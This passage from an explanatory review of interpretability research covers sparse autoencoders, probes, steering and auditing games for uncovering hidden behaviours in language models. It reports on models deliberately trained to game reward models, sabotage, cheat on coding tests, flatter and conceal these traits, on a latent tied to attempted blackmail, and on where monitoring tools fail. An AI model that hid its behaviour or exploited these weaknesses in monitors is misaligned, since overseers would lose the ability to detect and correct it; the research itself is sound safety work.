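Each number in h is the activity of one item in the SAE's dictionary, called a latent. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a latent is either active to some degree or silent. Each latent also has a fixed direction, which is a list of numbers as long as x. The SAE multiplies each direction by the latent's activity and adds up the results to rebuild the activation:

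x̂ = W_D h + b_D

Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the original and rebuilt numbers. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is λ, a constant the researcher chooses, multiplied by the sum of all the latents' activities. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the standard form. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the most active latents.

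Suppose an activation is (3, 4.2) and the dictionary has three latents with directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). With λ = 0.1, the SAE could describe the activation in these two ways:

| Active latents | Rebuilt activation | Reconstruction error | Sparsity penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at 3 and B at 4.2 | (3, 4.2) | 0 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| C at 5 | (3, 4) | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

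The description that uses only C is slightly wrong but has the lower loss. If λ were 0.01, the exact description would have the lower loss, 0.072 compared with 0.09. The researcher's choice of λ therefore affects which latents the SAE learns.

### Why researchers want sparsity

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, and only a few concepts are active at a time. The argument for sparsity is that, if this hypothesis is right, an SAE that rebuilds activations well from a few directions has probably found the ones the model uses, because the wrong directions would rebuild them badly.

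In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this argument on artificial activations. They created 3,200 random directions, added up about 20 at a time, and trained four kinds of SAE on the sums. When every direction appeared equally often, one kind of SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The other three recovered almost none, although they explained about two thirds of the variation in the activations.

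In a more realistic version, some directions were much rarer than others. The best SAE recovered 43% of them, and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, mainly the most common ones. All four explained about 71% of the variation, so their reconstruction scores couldn't be used to tell that one had recovered about five times as many directions. This is a particular problem for auditors, who may be looking for something the model rarely does.

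Sparsity can also distort what a latent represents. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE with separate "pig" and "mammal" latents needs to activate both for a sentence about pigs. It can activate just one if the "pig" latent also carries the information about mammals, but then the "mammal" latent comes to represent "mammals except pigs". Karvonen and colleagues describe this problem, called feature absorption, and give the example of a latent for words starting with S that doesn't activate on an arbitrary 5% of them. An overseer who relied on a "deception" latent could miss some kinds of deception for the same reason.

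### Scoring the labels

An SAE has too many latents to label by hand. In Korznikov and colleagues' main experiments on a small language model, each SAE had 73,728. Researchers therefore have one language model read passages that activate a latent and write a label, such as "terms related to measurements and quantities". They then give another model the label and new passages, and it predicts which passages activate the latent. The label score is usually the share of correct predictions. If half the passages activate the latent, guessing scores 0.5.

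This is a simulation test in which an AI model replaces the person and predicts one latent's activity instead of the whole model's output. A high score shows that the label describes when the latent is active, but not that the latent affects the model's behaviour or represents anything an overseer needs to know about.

Averaging the scores can also hide the most important failures. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind imagined an SAE that would have an excellent average score because most of its latents each respond to one specific pair of words, even though only a small group of unreadable latents rebuilds the activations. They recommend also giving more weight to latents that are active more often.

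### Labels for a network that has learned nothing

Adebayo and colleagues tested heat maps by replacing a classifier's weights with random numbers. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same test to SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on the original and randomised versions of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, then scored the labels of 100 latents from each SAE.

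In the larger models, latents from the randomised networks had label scores similar to those from the trained networks, but the gap was wider in the smallest models. As a control, the researchers gave each word a new random code every time it appeared, and the scores fell to about the level of guessing.

The likely reason is that a random network still turns the same word into similar activations each time. A latent can respond to that word, and a label such as "the word *green*" is easy to test. Heap and colleagues found that latents from randomised networks tended to respond to one word or a few. In the trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words, which suggests that they represent more abstract concepts. A developer who saw only the average label score could not tell whether an SAE had found anything the model had learned, though Heap and colleagues don't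 claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models.

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the language model. In one version, each latent's direction had to stay close to a random starting point. These SAEs scored about the same as ordinary ones on label scores (0.87 against 0.90), on identifying concepts from single latents (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing facts (0.73 against 0.72).

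This is less damning than it sounds, because "close" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. A direction could still have a learned component 0.6 times its total length, which is a lot in a space of 2,304 dimensions. When the researchers held the directions completely fixed, the editing score fell to about 0.6 and one design's explained variation fell from 0.85 to 0.58, so learning does improve those two scores. The score for identifying concepts hardly changed, probably because some of the many thousands of latents will match almost any concept by chance.

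### Do SAEs make better detectors?

An overseer who wants to detect a specific property, such as whether a user intends harm, can train a linear probe on the raw activations or a probe on a few SAE latents. If latents correspond to real concepts, the SAE probe should need fewer examples and be less likely to learn spurious correlations.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 datasets. The tasks included recognising front-page headlines and telling whether one statement followed from another. The SAE probes used the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes.

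The researchers tested how much SAE probes add to existing tools. For each dataset, they trained five kinds of ordinary classifier on the activations, chose the best using validation data, and measured its accuracy on separate test data. Then they added SAE probes to the candidates and repeated the process. This design avoids the common mistake of trying many SAE probes and reporting whichever does best on the test data, since some would beat the ordinary classifiers by luck.

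With plenty of data, the process selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly. The researchers then made the tasks harder, in ways that should have favoured SAEs:

- They cut the training data to as few as two examples.
- They made one class as rare as 5% of the examples.
- They gave up to half of the training examples the wrong label.
- They tested probes on a different kind of text, such as a translation.

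SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions. When labels were wrong or the text was changed, the validation data no longer resembled the test data, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with an ordinary one.

A good label can still mislead. For example, a latent labelled "mentions of living rooms" identified English sentences containing that phrase almost perfectly, scoring 0.99 where guessing gives 0.5. On sentences translated into French, its score fell to 0.64 because it didn't respond to the French phrase. A label score computed on English text would not have revealed this.

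An earlier study by Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAE probes. It had let them use each latent's highest activity anywhere in the text, while Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token (a word or part of a word). They tried the wider version on 60 of their datasets:

| SAE probes | Ordinary probes | SAE win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Whole text | Last token | 19.6% |
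| Last token or whole text | Last token or whole text | 8.7% |

Much of the apparent advantage came from reading the whole text. It shrank once the ordinary probes could do this too.

Smith and colleagues tested SAEs on a task closer to oversight, detecting harmful requests. They trained probes on requests disguised with some jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's refusals, and tested them on requests disguised with others. An ordinary linear probe scored above 0.999 on the new jailbreaks, where 1 is perfect. A probe using a single SAE latent could not fit the training data. Probes using about 20 latents did well on familiar data but noticeably worse on new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

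The ordinary probe scored too high for SAEs to beat, so this experiment could show only whether they matched it. On familiar data, a linear probe trained on activations that the SAE had rebuilt scored only about 0.002 lower than one trained on the original activations, but on new data it scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower. An SAE can therefore have a small reconstruction error on ordinary text and still lose information that matters in unfamiliar cases. These results contributed to DeepMind's decision to give SAE research a lower priority.

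### Do better scores go with better performance?

These contests compare SAEs with other tools. Testing the predictive validity of a criterion requires comparing SAEs with each other.

Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs generally rebuild activations better at the same level of sparsity, but probes built on them were only slightly better, and the trend was not statistically significant. With eight designs and widely scattered results, the experiment could have missed a modest link between reconstruction and probe performance. They also found that less sparse SAEs made better probes, which is evidence against treating sparsity as a criterion for this task.

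Karvonen and colleagues made a broader comparison, scoring more than 200 SAEs on eight measures. The designs that best combined sparsity and reconstruction were often not the best on other measures. The Matryoshka SAE, which learns broad and narrow concepts together, was slightly worse at reconstructing activations but did best on five of the eight measures at typical sparsity levels. No level of sparsity was best on every measure. Sparser SAEs often had better label scores, while less sparse ones were better at changing one fact about a city without disturbing others. Larger dictionaries improved label scores but, in most designs, worsened absorption.

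Most of these measures are themselves computed scores, and some are unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked six of the benchmark's tests, including a later version of one that uses the 113 datasets. One test trains a classifier on biased data, such as a set in which all doctors are men, then turns off the latents linked to gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. Another turns off the latents linked to one profession and checks whether only the classifier for that profession gets worse. At some settings, both scores fell as SAEs trained for longer, which would mean that training made the SAEs worse.

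The Matryoshka design had done best on both of these tests, so its lead now depends on the other three. Chanin also trained four variants of that design three times each. On many measures, a different variant scored best in each round of training. The measures' rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 across very different SAEs, but only 0.08 across these similar ones. The test with 113 datasets was the most reliable, but even it did not separate similar SAEs well. A developer who uses these measures to choose between two versions of one design could easily be choosing based on noise.

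### Steering a model

Researchers also steer a model by making a latent more active while the model writes. Turning up a "baseball" latent should make the model mention baseball. Steering tests whether a latent causes the behaviour its label suggests, which an auditor may need to know, although steering isn't an oversight task in itself.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with other ways to steer two language models. An AI judge scored each response 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria, which were including the target concept, following the user's instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which heavily penalises a low score on any of them. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single zero gives 0.

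Asking the model to include the concept worked best, followed by fine-tuning (training the model further). SAEs were not competitive. They also did poorly at detecting concepts, where one of the best methods was simply to subtract the average activation without the concept from the average with it. Unlike the other methods, SAEs had no labelled examples to learn from. But the researchers had taken the concepts from the SAEs' own labels, so each SAE supposedly had a latent for every concept.

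Many of those labels may have been poor. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, relabelled latents using the tags people put on their online forum posts. They looked for latents that were active on posts with a given tag and rarely active on others, and kept the 50 best matches. They also tuned the steering strength separately for each latent. SAE steering then came close to AxBench's fine-tuning result on several forums, but remained worse than prompting.

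So the original comparison underestimated how well SAEs can steer. But choosing the 50 best matches shows only that some latents steer well. An overseer interested in sabotage needs a latent for sabotage, and there may not be one. Prompting is a hard baseline to beat because developers train these models to follow instructions. Steering might be more useful with a model that hides its behaviour or refuses to cooperate, but neither experiment tested this.

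Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested predictive validity directly. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity, and gave each SAE a label score and a steering score. They then checked, for each of the 4,005 pairs of SAEs, whether the one with the better label score also steered better.

The rank correlation between label scores and steering scores was 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42). Leaving ties aside, a developer who chose between two of these SAEs by their label scores would pick the better one for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest for the sparsest SAEs (0.54) and disappeared for the least sparse.

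Wang and colleagues then selected latents by how much turning them up changed the model's confidence in its next word. Steering improved by about 52% on average over the best existing selection method, and the correlation between steering and label scores fell to about zero. The correlation may have fallen partly because the selected latents differed less in how well they steered, as when researchers compare only faithful methods. Still, for this task, measuring a latent's effect directly was more useful than scoring its label.

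### Locating a fact and predicting an effect

Another criterion for analysing a model's internals is whether a method correctly locates the part responsible for a behaviour. One common method is to corrupt the input, restore the original activations at one layer at a time, and record which layer's restoration brings back the right answer. If a fact is stored at that layer, editing the layer should be the best way to change the fact.

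Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that identifying a layer by whether restoring it restores the model's answer gave no insight into which layer to edit when replacing one fact with another. Edits worked well at layers other than the one the method had identified. In one variant of the task, the method's results were related to editing success, but knowing which layer had been edited predicted success far better. A method can therefore be right about which layer restores the answer without showing an engineer where to intervene.

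A latent's connections to other latents may be a better guide to its effects. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe two latents in an Anthropic model that both seemed to be about green. Suppressing the first changed the model's answer about the colour of grass from green to red, while suppressing the second had no effect on that answer. The second latent fed into others that write the numerical colour codes used in web pages, and suppressing it changed the model's answer about the code for green.

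The researchers collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents. In each group, only one affected the model's answer to a particular prompt. They asked a language model to rank the latents in each group by how likely each was to have affected the answer. On their scale, 0 means the right latent always came first, and random ranking would average 0.5.

| Information about each latent | Average rank of the right one |
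|---|---|
| Passages that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those passages and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those passages and the latents it feeds into | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Using the passages that researchers usually rely on to label latents was barely better than guessing. Connections helped, but the ranking was still often wrong. The test also covered only ten groups, and the researchers chose latents that looked alike, so ordinary latents may be easier to tell apart. In one further case, only one of several latents related to desperation had connections suggesting that the model would act on desperation, and only that latent made the model attempt blackmail in a test scenario.

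### Are SAEs for detection or discovery?

Subhash and Josh also discussed their 113-dataset study in a blog post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*. A reader replied that even an ideal SAE, with a clear latent for every concept the model uses, might lose such comparisons with ordinary probes. The model may have no single concept for "this headline was on the front page". An ordinary probe can then combine hundreds of weak clues, while an SAE probe can use only a few latents. The study also took all activations from the layer where ordinary probes worked best on average, and some concepts may be clear only at another layer.

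The reader concluded that the results matter little for discovery, where nobody knows in advance what to look for. Someone who replied agreed, but added that SAEs are much less useful in practice if they capture the model's concepts and not the ones people need. Both points seem right. A team that wants to detect harmful requests should train a linear probe, whatever the ideal SAE might do. But a linear probe needs labelled examples of what it detects, which an auditor looking for unknown behaviour doesn't have.

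The best evidence that SAEs help with discovery comes from flaws they revealed in datasets. When Smith and colleagues looked at the SAE latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests, one seemed to respond to question marks. They then realised that only the harmless set contained questions. They doubt they would have noticed this with linear probes alone. They corrected such flaws before comparing the methods, so the ordinary probes also benefited from what the SAEs had revealed.

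Kantamneni and colleagues made similar discoveries. Using one latent, they found that in a collection of human and AI writing, the AI texts more often ended with a full stop. Another latent was active on ungrammatical sentences that a well-known dataset had labelled as grammatical. They later found that ordinary probes could also reveal both flaws in the data. For the full stops, they ran a probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and looked at what activated it most.

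By then they knew what to expect, so this shows that ordinary probes can confirm the flaws, but not that anyone would have found the flaws with them. Subhash and Josh add that SAEs made the work much easier, partly because websites already offer labelled latents. They also think their method with ordinary probes could miss a flaw that was only the second or third strongest clue in the data.

None of these researchers compared people searching for unknown flaws with an SAE to people searching without one. Subhash and Josh suggest that SAEs might win a contest that required a lot of interpretability work in a short time. Auditing games come closer to such a contest.

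## Which tools help auditors find a language model's hidden behaviour?

In an auditing game, the organisers train a behaviour into a model without telling the auditors what it is. Because the organisers know the answer, they can directly measure how often auditors find it with and without a given tool. In the broadest comparison so far, tools that sent the model many varied prompts helped most. Tools that read the model's activations helped with some models but made audits of others less successful. A tool's score when tested on its own did not reliably predict how much it would help auditors.

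### A model with a hidden objective

Marks and colleagues ran the best-known auditing game in 2025. Their model had learned to seek high scores from reward models, which imitate human raters by scoring a language model's answers during training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model was trained. It first trained on made-up documents about an Oxford study of 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. An auditor might notice chocolate in an omelette recipe, but to win she has to discover that the model does such things to get high scores from reward models.

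Three of the four human teams won. But a team can play only once, because afterwards it knows the answer, and few people have the skills to play. Four games are also too few to show which tools helped the teams win.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can play the game any number of times from the same starting point. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It won 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its early ideas, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Both figures may be too high, because the researchers had also used this game to develop the agent.

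The agent relied on both data search and interpretability tools to win. But according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, agents succeeded with an SAE only if its training data included the made-up documents. The SAE may therefore have helped mainly by letting agents search for incriminating documents, which would not help an auditor whose SAE was not trained on them.

### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

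Testing tools on one model can't show which ones work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models by training Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, to have hidden behaviours. Each model has one of 14 behaviours. Some, such as flattery, appear in most conversations. Others appear only in particular settings. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treats everyone else normally.

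Sheshadri and colleagues instilled each behaviour in two ways. Some models learned from 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the model had shown the behaviour. After this step, document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and conversation-trained models on about 9%. The researchers then trained every model not to confess, again in two ways. In the milder method, the model imitated answers without confessions, and the stronger method also penalised confessions. Combining 14 behaviours with two ways of instilling them and two ways of hiding them gives 56 models.

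The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could always chat with the target model, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it also had an extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them matched the hidden behaviour. That rule is generous, because the agent could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. The agent made 16 attempts on each model in each set-up, or 896 per set-up.

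Several black-box tools get around the model's training to answer as a discreet assistant. Prefilling makes the model begin its answer with words the auditor chooses. User sampling makes it write the user's message instead of its own, and text completion makes it continue text outside any conversation. Each tool had a plain version, in which the agent wrote its own prompts, and a batch version, in which another AI model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts, ran them all and returned the results. A further tool gave the agent summaries of conversations that Petri, an automated tester, had held with the model.

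| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, batch version | 58.0% |
| User sampling, batch version | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, batch version | 51.6% |
| The plain versions of these three tools | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri's summaries | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The plain versions were no better than chat alone, although they use the same tricks as the batch versions. The batch versions helped mostly with document-trained models. Auditors using batch text completion found the behaviour in 86.6% of attempts on document-trained models with milder secrecy training and 82.6% on those with stronger training. The tool's overall success rate of 58.0% implies an average of about 31% on conversation-trained models.

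The five white-box tools were SAEs, two kinds of steering, the logit lens and an activation oracle. The logit lens shows the words that a middle layer of the network would predict, and an activation oracle is a language model that describes activations in words. These tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average on document-trained models with milder secrecy training. They changed it by less than a point on conversation-trained models with the same secrecy training, and lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points on models with stronger secrecy training.

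Across all 56 models, these gains and losses nearly cancel out. Honesty steering caused much of the loss. The other four white-box tools raised success by about 3 points on average, still far less than the 16 to 22 points gained from the batch tools.

SAEs clearly helped in one case. A document-trained model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, because latents about AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. It did better on the same model with other tools, succeeding in 14 attempts with the activation oracle and in 15 with either batch prefilling or batch text completion. This model was one of 12 that the researchers had used to tune their tools, including the filter that chose which SAE latents to show the agent, so the result may overstate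 how well the SAE would do on a new model.

### Why good evidence doesn't always help

Some tools revealed accurate evidence when the researchers tested them alone but did not help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and offer three explanations.

Agents often neglect good tools. In two thirds of the attempts where plain text completion was available, the agent never used it. When agents could prefill the model's response, they often chose opening words that the model would probably have used anyway. The batch versions of the tools avoid this problem by writing the prompts so that the agent doesn't have to.

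Misleading output can also distract the agent from questions that would have worked. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent investigated those faults. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of the agents with summaries used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which had little to do with the planted behaviours. The agent discovered one model's concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts with chat alone, but in 37 with Petri's summaries.

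Finally, an agent can draw the wrong conclusion from good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the answers the tests expected. The SAE showed latents about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a strong hint, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never checked for this kind of cheating. The agent also misread black-box evidence. Petri's summaries described a model that grew more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but the agent mistook this for sycophancy.

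A human auditor can recover some of the evidence that agents lose. In Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues' *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), an automated tester produced about 2,100 transcripts of conversations with each of five models, three of which researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. The tester's overall report and average scores clearly exposed only one saboteur. A researcher who read the highest-scoring transcripts correctly classified all five models within two hours. The summaries of individual transcripts had almost always flagged the sabotage, but it was hard to see in the overall report and averages because even the harmless models often behaved erratically. This was an easy test for the human auditor because the saboteurs did not try to hide.

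### Did cheap scores predict which tools would help?

Running the agent hundreds of times for every change to a tool is expensive, so Sheshadri and colleagues used two proxy tasks while developing their tools. In one, a language model reads the tool's output and makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, without talking to the target. In the other, a language model that knows the behaviour judges whether each piece of output is strong evidence of it. A tool passes for a target if at least 10% of the pieces are judged to be strong evidence.

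The proxy scores are interpretability criteria for auditing tools, and they are much closer to the real task than sparsity or reconstruction, but tools that did well on them often failed to help the agent. The 10% rule may be part of the reason, because a tool can pass even if the other 90% of its output is misleading. The researchers used the evidence score to help set the strength of honesty steering, yet it was the least successful of the 13 set-ups.

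The proxy tasks for SAEs and activation oracles also used readings from a single question, "What is your goal?", while the agent received readings from 50 prompts. A mismatch between the proxy results and the agent's results could therefore come from this difference in readings as well as from the agent's mistakes.

Correlating the 12 tools' proxy scores with how much each tool helped the agent would directly test whether the proxies predict usefulness. Sheshadri and colleagues instead use examples to explain the gap between the two, so its size is hard to judge. The proxies may still help reject tools that reveal nothing. They are less suited to choosing the best tool, because they don't measure whether the agent will use the tool, ignore its false leads and ask the right follow-up questions. A stronger agent might do all three better, which could make the same proxy scores more predictive.

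### Asking questions about activations

An SAE gives the auditor a list of latents to interpret. An activation oracle lets her ask a question instead, such as "Is this statement true?" In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer written questions using another model's activations as input. They used about a million examples with known answers. Some questions were about hidden instructions the other model had received, some asked for a yes-or-no judgement about a text, and others asked the oracle to predict the words before or after the ones that produced the activations.

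The researchers tested oracles on models that contain secrets. One group of models output hints about a secret word but never the word itself. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. On models that followed hidden instructions, it scored 59%, compared with 52%. But a black-box method beat the oracle on one of the three kinds of secret. The best black-box method overall was to have the model continue a user's message that began "The secret is..."

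In AuditBench, activation oracles were among the best white-box tools, beating chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. But their answers depend on how the question is worded. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewording could raise or lower their own oracles' scores by 10%. A leading question, such as whether the model thinks the user is Russian, may also produce a plausible "yes" unrelated to the activation. Training an oracle for a particular job may not solve this. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that further training on activations from secret-keeping models can leave an oracle unable to detect certain concepts.

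An auditor who has a copy of the model from before its latest training can compare the two versions. Minder and colleagues gave an agent the differences between the models' activations, and it identified the subject of the new training significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the models. Karvonen and colleagues' oracles, given the same kind of differences, did about as well as Minder and colleagues' tool and needed less tuning. But Kempf and colleagues (2026) found that simple black-box baselines were competitive at comparing models. An auditor should therefore try comparing the models' answers before building a tool to compare their activations.

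### Explanations that can be turned back into activations

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which turn an activation into text and the text back into an activation, don't need a question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train an NLA's two networks to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original. They measure success as

score = 1 − (average squared error of the NLA) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation).

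If always guessing the mean gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the NLA scores 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The NLAs in the study scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This score doesn't reward explanations for being readable or faithful. In early experiments, some NLAs wrote garbled text while their scores kept rising. The researchers prevented this by first training the NLA on another model's summaries of texts, then penalising it for drifting too far from its starting point. The writing still got steadily worse during training, but the explanations became more informative, for example about a user's occupation, so stopping when the prose was best would have produced a less informative tool.

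Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Fraser-Taliente et al., 2026) reports tests of NLAs on the model that had learned to please reward models. Agents without access to the training data discovered the hidden motive 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then found NLA explanations that called this a known reward-model bias. The NLA's training text had not included the made-up Oxford documents, so the NLA could not simply have been retrieving them.

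This is a clear benefit, but the agent still failed about six times in seven. The researchers had trained the NLA on a layer where earlier work had located the concept of reward-model bias. The output of NLAs trained on a later layer didn't mention reward models, and an auditor facing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. NLAs mainly helped the agent connect odd behaviours to their cause, and didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours it found. Agents that could search just the text from the model's first stage of training did well without an NLA and gained nothing from having one.

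### Checking the explanations

Nobody knows everything an activation represents, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked NLA explanations against other evidence. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The explanations mentioned the other language well before the model switched to it, which suggested that the model was guessing the user's native language. The researchers suspected that the cause was training examples that paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and they later found such examples in the data.

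The researchers also tested whether explanations described something that affected the model's output. While Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, an explanation suggested that the model planned to end it with "rabbit". The researchers edited the explanation to replace the rabbit with a mouse, changed related words to match, and turned both versions back into activations. Adding the difference between the two to the model's activations changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

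The researchers checked indirectly whether NLA explanations reflected the model's suspicion that it was being tested. Explanations mentioned a test more often on safety and ability tests than in ordinary use, and less often when the researchers rewrote test questions to be more realistic. These results support using NLAs to compare situations, but the share of explanations that mention a test may not equal the share of cases in which the model suspects one.

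NLAs also invent details. One explanation quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" from a text that did not contain it. False claims were common, though usually related to the real subject. For example, an explanation of a passage on Korean history might name a source that the passage never mentions. Claims about general themes were true more often than specific claims, and claims that recurred across neighbouring words were true more often than those that did not. An auditor can check claims about a text by reading it, but not claims about the model's reasoning. The researchers therefore use NLAs to suggest hypotheses, which they test by other means.

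### Does better reconstruction make a better auditing tool?

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that an explanation can contain enough information to identify an activation and still misdescribe it. Similarly, a library's shelf mark leads to exactly one book without describing its plot. Chalnev's results with a closely related tool, recounted in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), fit this argument. The tool's explanations identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

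Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, followed usefulness and reconstruction through training. They trained 12 NLAs on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, using four designs, and tested them repeatedly over 500 rounds. Some tests resembled auditing. In one, Qwen answered 30 questions with the right option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. A judge then used the NLA's explanation to decide whether the mark had caused Qwen's mistake. Every test score rose sharply in the first 100 rounds, but after that they diverged:

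| What the explanation should reveal | After the first 100 rounds |
|---|---|
| A secret word the model is hiding | Kept improving for most of training |
| A concept the researchers injected into the activations | Kept improving for most of training |
| Whether a misleading mark caused a mistake | No further improvement |
| The age group of a blog's author | No further improvement |
| The period in which a book was written | Declined |
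| How the model solved a mathematics problem | Declined |

Reconstruction kept improving throughout. It was therefore a good guide to usefulness early in training, when a developer could use it to tell a poor NLA from a decent one, but not later, when the choice would be between decent ones. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that information more useful for rebuilding the activation replaced information useful to an auditor. For the two scores that stopped improving, the activations may not contain much more of the relevant information.

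Factual accuracy is another possible criterion, but when Bazzani and Mossing penalised false claims throughout training, explanations became vague, since a vague claim is less likely to be false. Rewarding true claims and penalising false ones for only the last 50 rounds made explanations substantially more accurate and only slightly vaguer. Most other scores held up, although the NLAs became worse at reporting injected concepts.

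*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) changed the training goal instead. Its NLA learns the range of activations that would fit an explanation, rather than a single best guess. On three families of open models, this kept the gains in useful information while slowing the growth of invented claims and writing faults. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of invented claims stayed roughly flat in Claude models, so whether reconstruction training raises this rate may depend on the model or on how researchers measure it.

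Qwen usually guessed a writer's age group, period or native language more accurately from NLA explanations of a text than from the text itself. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was far more accurate than Qwen when it read only the text. An auditor who can have a stronger model read the target's transcripts may therefore gain less from an NLA than these tests suggest.

### Planted behaviours and unplanned ones

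Behaviours planted for an auditing game may be unusually easy to find. Minder and colleagues showed that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model's activations. A behaviour that develops gradually over ordinary training might leave a less obvious trace. In AuditBench, success varied with how the researchers had planted and hidden the behaviour. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% on models trained on documents and given milder secrecy training, and 22.2% on models trained on conversations and given stronger secrecy training. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which of these models best resembles a future model that hides its behaviour, and they recommend testing tools on many kinds of model.

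*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested activation tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. An AI predictor judged whether a particular feature of a prompt had caused a model's behaviour, and the researchers checked by editing the prompt. None of the three tools helped the predictor do better than it did with the transcript alone, even after Claude Fable 5 had optimised its use of them overnight. The same kinds of tools had clearly helped in auditing games with narrowly trained models. When a feature had caused the behaviour, NLA explanations made the causal link explicit only 0.6% of the time. They usually included both the feature and the behaviour, but the predictor could already see both in the transcript.

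This is a reason to doubt that success in auditing games carries over to ordinary models. But the two tests differ in more than whether the behaviour was planted. In the games, the agent had to discover something hidden in the model, while here the predictor had to judge a cause it had been given. Tools that reveal what a model represents could help with discovery but be of little use for judging a given cause.

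AuditBench also had an unintended defect. Some models with stronger secrecy training finished an answer and then added a made-up reply from the user. Sheshadri and colleagues discovered this by having a language model read 11,060 audit transcripts, without looking at activations. About a fifth of the transcripts contained the fault. They traced it to training data that included some users' messages among the answers to imitate, then corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. Claude's unexpected Russian was also visible to anyone reading the transcripts, and the NLA's contribution was a possible explanation for it.

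## Do interpretability criteria predict success at catching deception?

Detecting deception is a narrower task than auditing, and two criteria might help in deciding which evidence to rely on: how accurately a probe sorts labelled examples of honest and deceptive replies, and how readable the model's written reasoning is. Both are useful for kinds of deception that researchers have already collected, but there is much less evidence that they predict success on new kinds. Readability has also become a weaker guide in 2026, because newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down.

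### Deception and error

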